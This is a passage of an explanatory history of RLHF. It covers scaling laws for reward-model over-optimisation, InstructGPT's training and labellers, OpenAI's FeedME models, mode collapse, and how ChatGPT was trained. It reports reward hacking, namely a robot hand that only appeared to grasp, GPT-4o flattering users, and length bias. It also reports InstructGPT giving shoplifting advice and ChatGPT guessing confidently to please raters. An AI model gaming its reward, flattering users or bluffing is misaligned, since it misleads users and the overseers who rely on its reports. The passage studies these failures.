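Larger proxies had a smaller β, so over-optimisation began later. If β in the example falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the peak moves from d = 2.5 to d = 5 and the best gain doubles to 2.5. More data also helped, though less regularly. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, while using 8,000 different ones helped substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started better, but both peaked at almost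 the same divergence.

In these experiments, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, and it had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

### Why the real score falls

Random error in the reward model cannot explain the decline by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then favors high true scores and high noise equally. On average, the true score rises half as much as the proxy score, but it never falls.

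Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy had learned from. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model can learn to reward length, and the policy then keeps lengthening its answers after this stops improving them. Stiennon and colleagues had found a bias toward length. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, their larger reward model scored the shorter version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while people preferred it about three-quarters of the time.

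New comparisons of the policy's latest outputs should help with this problem. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final gold score. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round, and they did not test the result.

Their design also leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people really want. Such a gap allowed a robot hand to be rewarded for only appearing to grasp an object, and GPT-4o for flattering its users in 2025. Real over-optimisation could therefore be worse than the curves suggest.

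### Later tests of the curves

Some newer methods train the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found over-optimisation in these methods too. They measured quality using GPT-4's judgements, and the reinforcement learning curve fitted their results well. A quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the evidence that quality declines is stronger than the evidence for one exact formula.

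Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 600 to about 10,000 comparisons raises the best achievable gain as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000. The rule held approximately even when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

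Their theory also implies that the useful amount of divergence for a policy grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a much larger dataset justifies only slightly more optimisation. For the smallest proxy, however, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of a logarithm. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweights existing answers, but they have not yet tried the rule with human labels or a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

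## 2022: InstructGPT and its three fine-tuning steps

By the end of 2021, OpenAI had used human feedback to train separate models for summaries, books and web answers. With InstructGPT it applied the method to almost anything a customer might ask of GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned GPT-3 models of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters in three steps:

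1. Labellers wrote answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. Labellers ranked answers that earlier models had written, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The fine-tuned model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and PPO updated the model towards higher scores.

Stiennon and colleagues had already used the same three steps to train models to summarise text. After InstructGPT, the sequence became the standard way to turn a base model into an assistant. Lambert still organises his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, around this "canonical RLHF recipe".

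### Where the prompts came from

OpenAI wanted to train on the instructions people give to a model, but customers rarely gave GPT-3 instructions because it did not reliably follow them. Labellers therefore wrote the first prompts. They made up some tasks freely, wrote others with solved examples attached, and based the rest on uses described in applications for API access. OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT on answers to these prompts, using only supervised fine-tuning, and released it as a test version in January 2021.

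Customers could try that model in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on their prompts. Ouyang and colleagues removed personal information and near-duplicates, took at most about 200 prompts from each customer, and tested the final models only on prompts from customers whose data they had not trained on. Customers asked for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement, in about 46% of the prompts, asked a general question in 12%, and asked for ideas in 11%. At least 96% of the prompts were in English.

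| Step | Training prompts | Written by labellers | From customers | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | One answer |
| 2. Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| 3. PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The number of training prompts in the first step overstates the variety of the data. When a labeller wrote one instruction with several solved examples, the researchers made several prompts from it by showing different selections of the examples. The answers were also short. Half of those written for labellers' own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer.

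### Step 1: Imitating the labellers

One of the published prompts defines serendipity as happy events that happen by chance and asks for a sentence using the word. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 responded with three more definitions, each followed by the same request. A labeller wrote a sentence in which running into Margaret and being introduced to Tom was "a fortunate stroke of serendipity".

Suppose the labeller's sentence has 18 tokens and GPT-3 gives each of them a probability of 0.1, so the whole sentence has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. If training triples the probability of every token, the sentence becomes about 390 million times as likely. The model will still almost never write those exact words, but it becomes much more likely to write a sentence of that kind instead of another definition.

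Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on the demonstrations for 16 passes. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting answers it had not trained on, which is usually a reason to stop. They continued because its own answers kept getting higher scores from the reward model and higher ratings from people, and they used the reward model's scores to choose the final version. This supervised model was their main baseline. Reinforcement learning started from a slightly different model, trained for only two passes over the demonstrations with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

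### Step 2: Turning rankings into a reward

In the second step, labellers saw between 4 and 9 answers to the same prompt. They rated each one from 1 to 7 and then ranked them all. Most answers came from supervised models, and some came from models already trained with PPO.

A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. The loss for one prompt x is the average over its pairs:

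loss = −[ 2 / (K(K − 1)) ] × Σ log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

In each pair, y₁ is the answer the labeller preferred and y₂ is the other. r is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function. Each term is the loss OpenAI had used for single comparisons since 2017. Without averaging, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

Suppose a labeller ranks four answers to the serendipity prompt in the order below, and a half-trained reward model gives them these invented scores:

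- A, a sentence that uses the word correctly: 0.8
- B, the definition again, followed by a correct sentence: 1.0
- C, a sentence that uses the word to mean a good mood: −0.2
- D, three more definitions: −1.0

| Pair (preferred first) | Difference in score | Predicted chance of this choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −0.2 | 45% | 0.80 |
| A, C | +1.0 | 73% | 0.31 |
| A, D | +1.8 | 86% | 0.15 |
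| B, C | +1.2 | 77% | 0.26 |
| B, D | +2.0 | 88% | 0.13 |
| C, D | +0.8 | 69% | 0.37 |

The average loss is 0.34. The pair A and B contributes the most to it because the reward model has them in the wrong order. Adding up the gradients from all six pairs gives a push of +0.16 on the score of A, −0.03 on B, −0.03 on C and −0.10 on D.

The researchers kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same update because the reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs into a single dataset. It fitted the particular answers in the data at the expense of accuracy on new ones. Each answer from a ranking of nine appeared in eight pairs, so one pass over the shuffled data could train the model on the same answer eight times. With all 36 pairs in one update, the model trains on each answer once per pass and has to score it only once instead of eight times. This greatly improved accuracy on new comparisons,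 although a second pass over the data still caused overfitting.

The researchers used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of all three sizes. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have predicted rankings better, but its training was less stable and using it would have made PPO require far more compute. The researchers also shifted all the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. A positive score means the reward model rates an answer above the average demonstration.

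### Step 3: PPO with a pretraining term

OpenAI used people's rankings of answers to train a reward model for InstructGPT. In the third step, the reward model scored new answers that no person had rated. Tech Brew (2022) left out the reward model when it reported that OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the responses people had rated well.

The policy learns to maximise

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

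The first average is over customers' prompts x and the answers y that the policy π writes to them. The supervised model from which π started is ρ. The second average is over passages z from GPT-3's pretraining data. The two coefficients work as follows:

- β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. Labellers gave poor ratings to models trained with β at 0 or at 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.
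- γ sets the strength of ordinary next-token prediction on pretraining text, which continues alongside the reinforcement learning. The researchers used 27.8. In each update, the program calculates the gradient from PPO and the gradient from the pretraining text, multiplies the second by γ and adds them together.

Ouyang and colleagues called the method PPO-ptx when it included the pretraining term and PPO when γ was 0. The name InstructGPT normally refers to the PPO-ptx models.

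The serendipity prompt came from a labeller, so it would not have appeared in this step, but the arithmetic is the same for a customer's prompt. Suppose the policy repeats the definition and adds a correct sentence, and the reward model scores this answer 1.0. If the policy is now 22,000 times as likely to write it as the supervised model was, the logarithm is 10 and the penalty is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. The total reward is 0.8. If the value model, a separate network that predicts the reward, predicted 0.5, the reward is 0.3 higher than predicted and PPO makes the answer more likely. Another rollout lists more definitions, scores −1.0 and has no penalty. Its reward is 1.5 lower than the predicted 0.5, so PPO makes it less likely.

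With β this low, one extra point of reward offsets the penalty for 50 nats of drift, so training can change the model a lot as long as the reward model scores the changes well.

The real 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT did repeat the definition, then gave the example of Lori, who moved to a city and stumbled on the perfect marketing job. OpenAI told labellers in the final evaluation to count repeating information from the question as a fault, but the training had evidently not removed this repetition.

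The policy generated about 256,000 answers in total, about eight for each prompt. PPO processed them in batches of 512, splitting each batch into eight small updates. It made one pass over each batch, compared with four in the GPT-2 experiments. For every answer, the model also trained on eight pretraining examples, which doubled the training time.

### The labellers and their preferences

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. It screened candidates because the prompts could touch on sensitive subjects. Researchers checked how often a candidate agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which answers were best, and they graded the candidate's own answers to delicate prompts. The rough thresholds were 75% agreement and an average grade of 6 out of 7. Researchers also asked which topics and cultural groups the candidate felt able to judge,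 because they wanted a varied team but could not legally hire by demographic group.

OpenAI told the labellers of the training data to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truth and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told labellers that truth and harmlessness mattered more for most tasks. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. The evaluation therefore applied a somewhat different standard from the one the reward model had learned.

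Labellers agreed with each other on which answer was better 72.6% of the time. Members of a second group, who had produced no training data and had not been screened, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the agreement did not simply result from selecting people who thought like the researchers. The second group also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first did. The researchers then split the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the remaining group with 69.6%.

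These results are encouraging, but both groups of labellers came from the same two suppliers. Nineteen labellers answered a voluntary survey. About 22% of them were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a degree. Most said they were fairly paid, though OpenAI did not publish their wages.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned GPT-3 with the "stated preferences of a specific group of people" rather than with human values in general. Labellers made the choices, but researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Customers chose the prompts, and for most of the project OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees. Labellers did not know why a customer had written a prompt, so they had to guess what the customer wanted.

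OpenAI usually had only one person label each comparison, to save money. A reward model trained on such data learns something like an average preference, even where people are sharply divided. The researchers suggested that for text about a minority group, it might be better to give more weight to that group's views.

### Two results that are often confused

In the most famous result, labellers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. They did so even when GPT-3 received a prefix with solved examples to help it follow instructions. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour searching for the best prefix, and the team used the one that earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model.

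Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, with a margin of error of 3 points, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given the helpful prefix. Retellings often apply the 85% figure to the smaller InstructGPT. For instance, *How InstructGPT is trained* (2025) says evaluators preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model to the large GPT-3 85% of the time, which greatly exaggerates the small model's result.

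The customers' prompts came from people using an early InstructGPT, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with prompts customers had written for GPT-3, and the results changed little.

OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Labellers preferred the large InstructGPT, trained on tens of thousands of prompts with human judgements, to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The public collections were a poor match for what OpenAI's customers asked for. They consist largely of tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

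### Truthfulness and toxicity

On tasks that required the model to use only information in the prompt, such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made something up in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The evidence on general knowledge is weaker. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Under automatic marking, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% for the large GPT-3 to 69% for the large InstructGPT. Human raters found only a small improvement, and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues thanked Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, for pointing out that the automatic marking overstated the gains. In the first version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and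 informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. They changed this to "more often" in the conference version.

For toxicity, the result depended on the instructions. The researchers gave the models the openings of sentences, many of them offensive, and a program rated the continuations from 0 to 1. The 175-billion-parameter models scored as follows:

| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
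| None | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Be polite and respectful | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.29 | 0.40 |

The training made the model better at following instructions, but it was less toxic than GPT-3 only when prompted to be. On two tests of social bias, it did no better than GPT-3.

### The alignment tax

Plain PPO made the models worse at several standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", meaning the price in other abilities of making a model do what people want. They worried that developers would avoid a method with a high tax and use less aligned but more capable models instead. The pretraining term was their remedy. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included solved examples:

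| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised only | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic from a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (a series of questions about a passage) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Translation from French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

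The pretraining term reversed most of the performance loss, and the model trained with it scored higher than GPT-3 on three of the five tests. The term worked less well when the prompt contained no solved examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the PPO model 13.1 and the PPO-ptx model 15.2, so the term recovered only about a seventh of the loss. OpenAI's claim in its announcement that "we don't have to compromise on GPT‑3's capabilities" is too strong given that result.

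A stronger KL penalty did not solve the problem. When the researchers raised β to 2.0 on the smallest model, a hundred times its usual value, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect skills that those prompts rarely use. The pretraining text covers a much wider range, but training on it can also bring back faults, since GPT-3 learned its toxic language from the same data. Ouyang and colleagues suggested filtering the text first.

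### Less than 2% of GPT-3's compute

Training the large models took the following amounts of compute, measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine completes in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| Training | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO-ptx) | 60 | 1.6% |

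Reinforcement learning used about 12 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning, partly because the policy had to generate every answer it learned from and partly because of the added pretraining text. Both used far less compute than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing in aligning existing models was then more cost-effective than training larger ones. Their figures do not include the cost of the labellers.

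OpenAI suggested that fine-tuning "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with a prompt. It reasoned that fine-tuning could teach the model little that was new, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. The small amount of compute makes this explanation plausible but does not prove it.

### How much the reinforcement learning added

The paper directly compares InstructGPT with a model that had only supervised fine-tuning, which could account for much of the improvement because it trains the model to answer, using thousands of good examples. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the supervised model of the same size 73.4% of the time, with a margin of error of 2 points.

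The supervised step was important too. Labellers preferred T0's outputs to the supervised model's in only 26.8% of comparisons and FLAN's in 29.8%, and they rated plain GPT-3 below both. The supervised model therefore probably beat GPT-3 in labellers' preferences by about as much as InstructGPT beat the supervised model.

On other measures, the benefit of reinforcement learning varied. On TruthfulQA, the supervised model's automatic score was 27%, hardly better than GPT-3's 25%, so nearly all of the measured gain came with reinforcement learning. But the supervised models made up information less often than InstructGPT in tasks such as summarising. Human raters also judged their continuations the least toxic, but the worst fit for the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues thought these continuations might simply be very short or broken.

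The researchers had used the reward model to pick the best supervised model, which made the comparison fairer to supervised fine-tuning. But InstructGPT still had an advantage, because its training used rankings for 33,207 prompts as well as the demonstrations. If labellers had spent the hours they spent ranking on writing more demonstrations, the supervised model would probably have been better, but the researchers did not test by how much. Stiennon and colleagues had left the same question open in their earlier work on summaries.

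### Remaining faults

InstructGPT often accepted false premises. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer but that some experts believed a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. It also hedged too much. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it wrote that the result could not be predicted accurately, and only then suggested that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the reward model had caused the hedging, because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts. InstructGPT also had trouble with instructions that set several conditions, such as listing ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. In an account by Scale AI (2022), Long Ouyang, the paper's first author, named yes-or-no questions as another weakness.

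The model could apply what it had learned outside its training data, but unevenly. Given a French request for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote the story in French. When the same request was in Swedish, it wrote the story in English and sometimes called the frog "the groda", using the Swedish word.

Ouyang and colleagues thought that perhaps InstructGPT's greatest limitation was that it complied with harmful requests. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced a list of similar questions, such as how to get away with murder. InstructGPT was better at following instructions, so it gave practical advice, including switching bar codes and bribing an employee. The researchers had prioritized helpfulness during training and left refusals for later work, partly because they expected that a model trained to refuse might also turn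 down innocent requests.

The models that OpenAI made the default in its API differed from those in the paper. OpenAI trained them on the same human feedback, but with a "similar but slightly different training method", which it promised to describe in a later publication.

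## 2022–2023: Which GPT-3.5 models were trained with reinforcement learning, and how ChatGPT was described

OpenAI never published a paper on the "similar but slightly different" method it used to train the InstructGPT models in its API. In late 2022 it published a documentation page, the "Model index for researchers", which listed how it had trained each model. According to the index, OpenAI had not used PPO on the InstructGPT models that customers had been using since January. The only model listed under PPO was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in November 2022, the same month as ChatGPT.

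### FeedME: imitating the top-rated answers

OpenAI called the other method FeedME. It is a form of supervised fine-tuning that works as follows:

1. Existing models write answers to prompts.
2. Labellers rate the overall quality of each answer on a seven-point scale.
3. OpenAI keeps only the answers rated 7 and adds demonstrations written by people.
4. The new model learns to imitate all of these texts.

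FeedME uses the ratings only to choose what goes into the dataset, which the model is then trained to imitate in the ordinary way. There is no reward model, and the model being trained gets no scores for its own answers. Answers rated 6 are left out just as those rated 1 are, so the model never learns directly what to avoid.

FeedME is still closely related to reinforcement learning. If the model being trained had written the answers itself, raising the probability of those rated 7 would be a policy-gradient step with no baseline and a reward of 1 for a 7 and 0 for anything else. But FeedME uses a fixed set of older outputs, whereas PPO repeatedly samples new answers from the updated model and scores them.

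An invented example with the moon-landing prompt shows how much this can matter. Suppose the older models respond in three ways, and the new model starts out with the same habits:

| Response | Share before training | Chance of a 7 | Share after FeedME | Share after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear explanation | 10% | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| A correct explanation that is too difficult | 40% | 20% | 50% | 1% |
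| A list of further requests | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |

FeedME multiplies each share by the chance of a 7 and rescales the results, so the two kinds of explanation end up equally common. The last column shows the best possible policy when the reward is the chance of a 7 and the KL penalty has β = 0.1. Reinforcement learning favours the response with the highest average reward much more strongly than FeedME does, so it should produce less varied outputs.

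A commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a LessWrong post, asked Jan Leike which models wrote the rated answers. Leike replied that they were "a mix of previously trained models", with few if any answers from base models. He did not specify how OpenAI had trained those models. If some were trained with reinforcement learning, FeedME could have passed their behavior on to the models trained on their answers.

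### The released models

Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* drew the same line as the index. It described text-davinci-002 as a product of supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 as "a true reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF) model". Together with OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT, the index gives this picture:

| Model | Date | Fine-tuning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
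| davinci-instruct-beta | January 2021 | Supervised, on human demonstrations | Model index |
| text-davinci-001 | January 2022 | FeedME | Model index |
| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | FeedME | Model index |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | PPO with a reward model | Model index |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Supervised, then PPO with reward models | ChatGPT announcement |

Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are both based on code-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model. Comparing them therefore comes closer to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning than comparing either with the original GPT-3. However, OpenAI noted in the index that it generally used the best data available when it trained each model, so differences between the two may also reflect differences in their training data.

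### A favourite random number

By the time the index became widely known, text-davinci-002 was already a standard example of what reinforcement learning does to a language model. In November 2022, a researcher who goes by Janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, originally titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Mode collapse is when a model that could produce many different outputs keeps producing only a few.

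Janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. The original GPT-3 base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight bias toward 42. Text-davinci-002 was strongly biased toward 97. With other wordings, its most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10% to 70%. An even spread would give each number about 1%. The bias mostly disappeared when the prompt imitated a Python programming session.

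When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 also gave a stock reply that there was no one answer and that individuals had to decide for themselves. It often assigned each token a probability above 99%. Janus edited the reply partway through, adding that some people believe in bugs because they mistake shadows for substance, but the model's continuation still ended with the same sentence, word for word.

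Some people suggested raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely. At temperature T, a program raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. Janus found that a temperature of 1.4 changed little and that 1.9 soon produced word salad. Invented numbers show why. Suppose the favourite token has a probability of 99%, ten sensible alternatives share 0.99%, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the last 0.01%:

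| Temperature | Favourite | Sensible alternatives | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 91% | 7% | 3% |
| 1.9 | 39% | 10% | 51% |

The nonsense overtakes the sensible alternatives before they become common, so temperature cannot restore the variety of the base model.

### The correction

Janus then heard from several sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Janus added a correction to the post and wrote the *Update* to tell more people. Over several months, Janus had discussed these behaviours "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, and nobody had objected. In the acknowledgements of the original post, Janus even thanked people at OpenAI for useful discussions.

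OpenAI's wording had encouraged the mistake. In January 2022 OpenAI described reinforcement learning from human feedback as the core technique behind InstructGPT and announced that "these InstructGPT models" were now the default in its API. Only a footnote disclosed that the API models had been trained differently. In 2025 the forum post *openai lied about sft vs rlhf* called this a definitive case of lying. One reply was that OpenAI had not explicitly lied, though a reader could easily get the wrong idea and the organisation did little to correct it. The reply is more accurate, since the footnote was correct and public, but the main text described one training method while offering customers models trained with another.

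Reinforcement learning remained a possible cause of reduced variety after the correction. Janus pointed to two examples from OpenAI models trained with it: the over-optimised summaries of 2020, which repeated "pls halp", and stories from another model that kept ending in wedding parties. Janus's revised view was that some other training method could also cause this narrowing.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), also from Conjecture, tried the number prompts on text-davinci-003 and did not find the same preference for 97. Across four prompts, the base, FeedME and PPO models did not rank consistently by how spread out their probabilities were. The post suggested that the KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks, may protect variety during reinforcement learning. That is plausible, but OpenAI did not disclose the strength of the penalty for text-davinci-003,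 and the InstructGPT researchers had set theirs low enough to allow a lot of drift.

One unconvinced commenter wrote that text-davinci-002 could vary the topic and form of Japanese waka verse, while text-davinci-003 produced only greeting-card sentiment. The spread of next-token probabilities would not reveal this, because a model can have many ways to word each line and still end every story with a wedding. A proper test would have to compare the meaning of whole texts. The post's author had tried this with an OpenAI tool that represents texts as points in space, but it placed similar texts far apart.

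To the commenter, the base model's outputs seemed the most varied and text-davinci-003's the least. That fits the theory, but it is one person's experience with a few kinds of poem. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a later overview, lists both RLHF and instruction tuning among the causes of lost variety. The evidence from these models is stronger for the broad claim that post-training narrows outputs than for the claim that reinforcement learning in particular does. Nobody can now settle the question with the original API models, because OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that text-davinci-001, -002 and -003 would become unavailable on 4 January 2024.

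### Inference from outside

OpenAI had published so little about GPT-3.5 that other researchers had to work out its history from model names, documentation, benchmark scores and their own conversations with the models. Fu, Peng and Khot posted the best-known attempt, *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?*, on 11 December 2022, less than two weeks after ChatGPT appeared.

Fu and colleagues inferred that code-davinci-002 did not descend from the original GPT-3. Its training data ran to 2021, and its context window was several times longer than GPT-3's 2,048 tokens, which would have been hard to achieve by extending the older model. They also suspected that training on code had given the GPT-3.5 models their ability to reason through a problem in steps. The original GPT-3, which was trained on little code, could not do this, while several models trained on code could. They acknowledged that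 this was a correlation and that the source of the ability remained an open question.

Some of the researchers' evidence changed after publication, and *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* (2023), a later repost, preserves some of the revisions. They had written that text-davinci-001 could not do step-by-step reasoning at all. Denny Zhou, a researcher at Google, corrected them, saying that it could, but much less well. This weakened their argument about code, since they had ruled out instruction tuning as the cause because the model supposedly lacked this ability. They also dated text-davinci-002 to May or June 2022, although it had been available since March.

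They reasoned that most of the new behaviours should come from reinforcement learning, because text-davinci-002 had only supervised fine-tuning, while text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT also had reinforcement learning. They listed longer answers, balanced treatment of political events, and refusals of improper requests and of questions beyond the model's knowledge. The longer answers are a good candidate, because OpenAI had seen reinforcement learning lengthen summaries in 2020. The refusals are less certain, because ChatGPT also learned from new conversations written by trainers. If those contained refusals, supervised fine-tuning could have taught it to refuse.

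Fu and colleagues also noted that the later models did not improve at everything. Code-davinci-002 still had the best results on many benchmarks, and ChatGPT seemed to make little use of solved examples in a prompt. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) tested six models on 21 language-understanding datasets and likewise found that performance did not improve steadily from one model to the next, especially once OpenAI introduced RLHF. This resembles the alignment tax that Ouyang and colleagues measured on InstructGPT.

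### How OpenAI trained ChatGPT

In its announcement on 30 November 2022, OpenAI (2022) wrote that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in data collection. The starting point was a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year. The steps were:

1. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They could consult suggestions written by a model.
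2. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue, and used them for supervised fine-tuning.
3. Trainers chatted with the resulting model. OpenAI picked one of the model's messages at random, generated several alternatives to it, and had trainers rank them.
4. OpenAI trained reward models on the rankings and then used PPO, as it had for InstructGPT.
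5. OpenAI repeated the process several times.

ChatGPT could handle follow-up questions probably because the first two training steps used conversations, whereas InstructGPT had learned mainly from single requests. According to OpenAI's description, trainers ranked alternative versions of one message at a time. They could rank a reply higher for fitting the conversation so far, but the ranking did not measure whether the reply led to a better conversation later.

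Repeating the process lets trainers mark down faults that the previous round introduced, such as padded replies. This corrects padding only if the trainers dislike it, but OpenAI reported that they preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

### "No source of truth"

OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's wordiness on trainers' preference for longer answers and on over-optimisation, citing papers by Stiennon and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues. ChatGPT also overused certain phrases, such as reminding users that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. It usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant when it should have asked. Slightly rewording a question could determine whether it answered or claimed not to know, and it sometimes complied with harmful requests.

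The most serious problem was that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but false answers. OpenAI gave three reasons why this was hard to fix.

Reinforcement learning had "no source of truth" because the reward came from a model of what trainers preferred. Suppose ChatGPT has a 20% chance of correctly guessing the date of an obscure battle, and trainers notice one wrong date in ten. An answer that looks right scores 1, an answer known to be wrong scores 0, and an admission of ignorance scores 0.5. A guess then scores 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92 on average, so training favours guessing. If trainers caught every error, a guess would average only 0.2, so training would favour admitting ignorance.

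Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly. The demonstrations could also mislead it, because the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned, while trainers write answers from their own knowledge. If a trainer supplies the date of the battle and the model has never learned it, imitation teaches the model to state dates it hasn't learned. The model also learns to withhold a correct answer when a trainer admits ignorance about something the model has learned.

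OpenAI released ChatGPT free of charge as a "research preview", asked users to report bad outputs and false alarms from its content filter, and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits.

### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI did not follow the ChatGPT announcement with a paper. For InstructGPT, it had published the number of prompts at each step, the coefficients in the reward, the compute and a survey of the labellers, but the ChatGPT announcement includes none of these. OpenAI also did not disclose the size of the model or its reward models, how many conversations and rankings it collected, how many rounds it ran, or whether it kept the pretraining term that had reduced the alignment tax, and it did not describe the trainers or their instructions. It said that it used "the same methods as InstructGPT", which suggests answers to some of these questions but confirms few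 of them.

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a comparison between ChatGPT and a version trained with only the supervised step. Without one, people drew opposite conclusions about what reinforcement learning had contributed. In the discussion around *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one side held that imitation learning "works nearly as well" for commercial purposes. The other replied that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and so deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. But ChatGPT also had a newer base model, training conversations written by trainers, and a free chat website. The closest to a direct measurement is still the labellers' preference for InstructGPT over its supervised baseline. That result came from an older base model and mostly single requests, so it is only a rough guide to ChatGPT.

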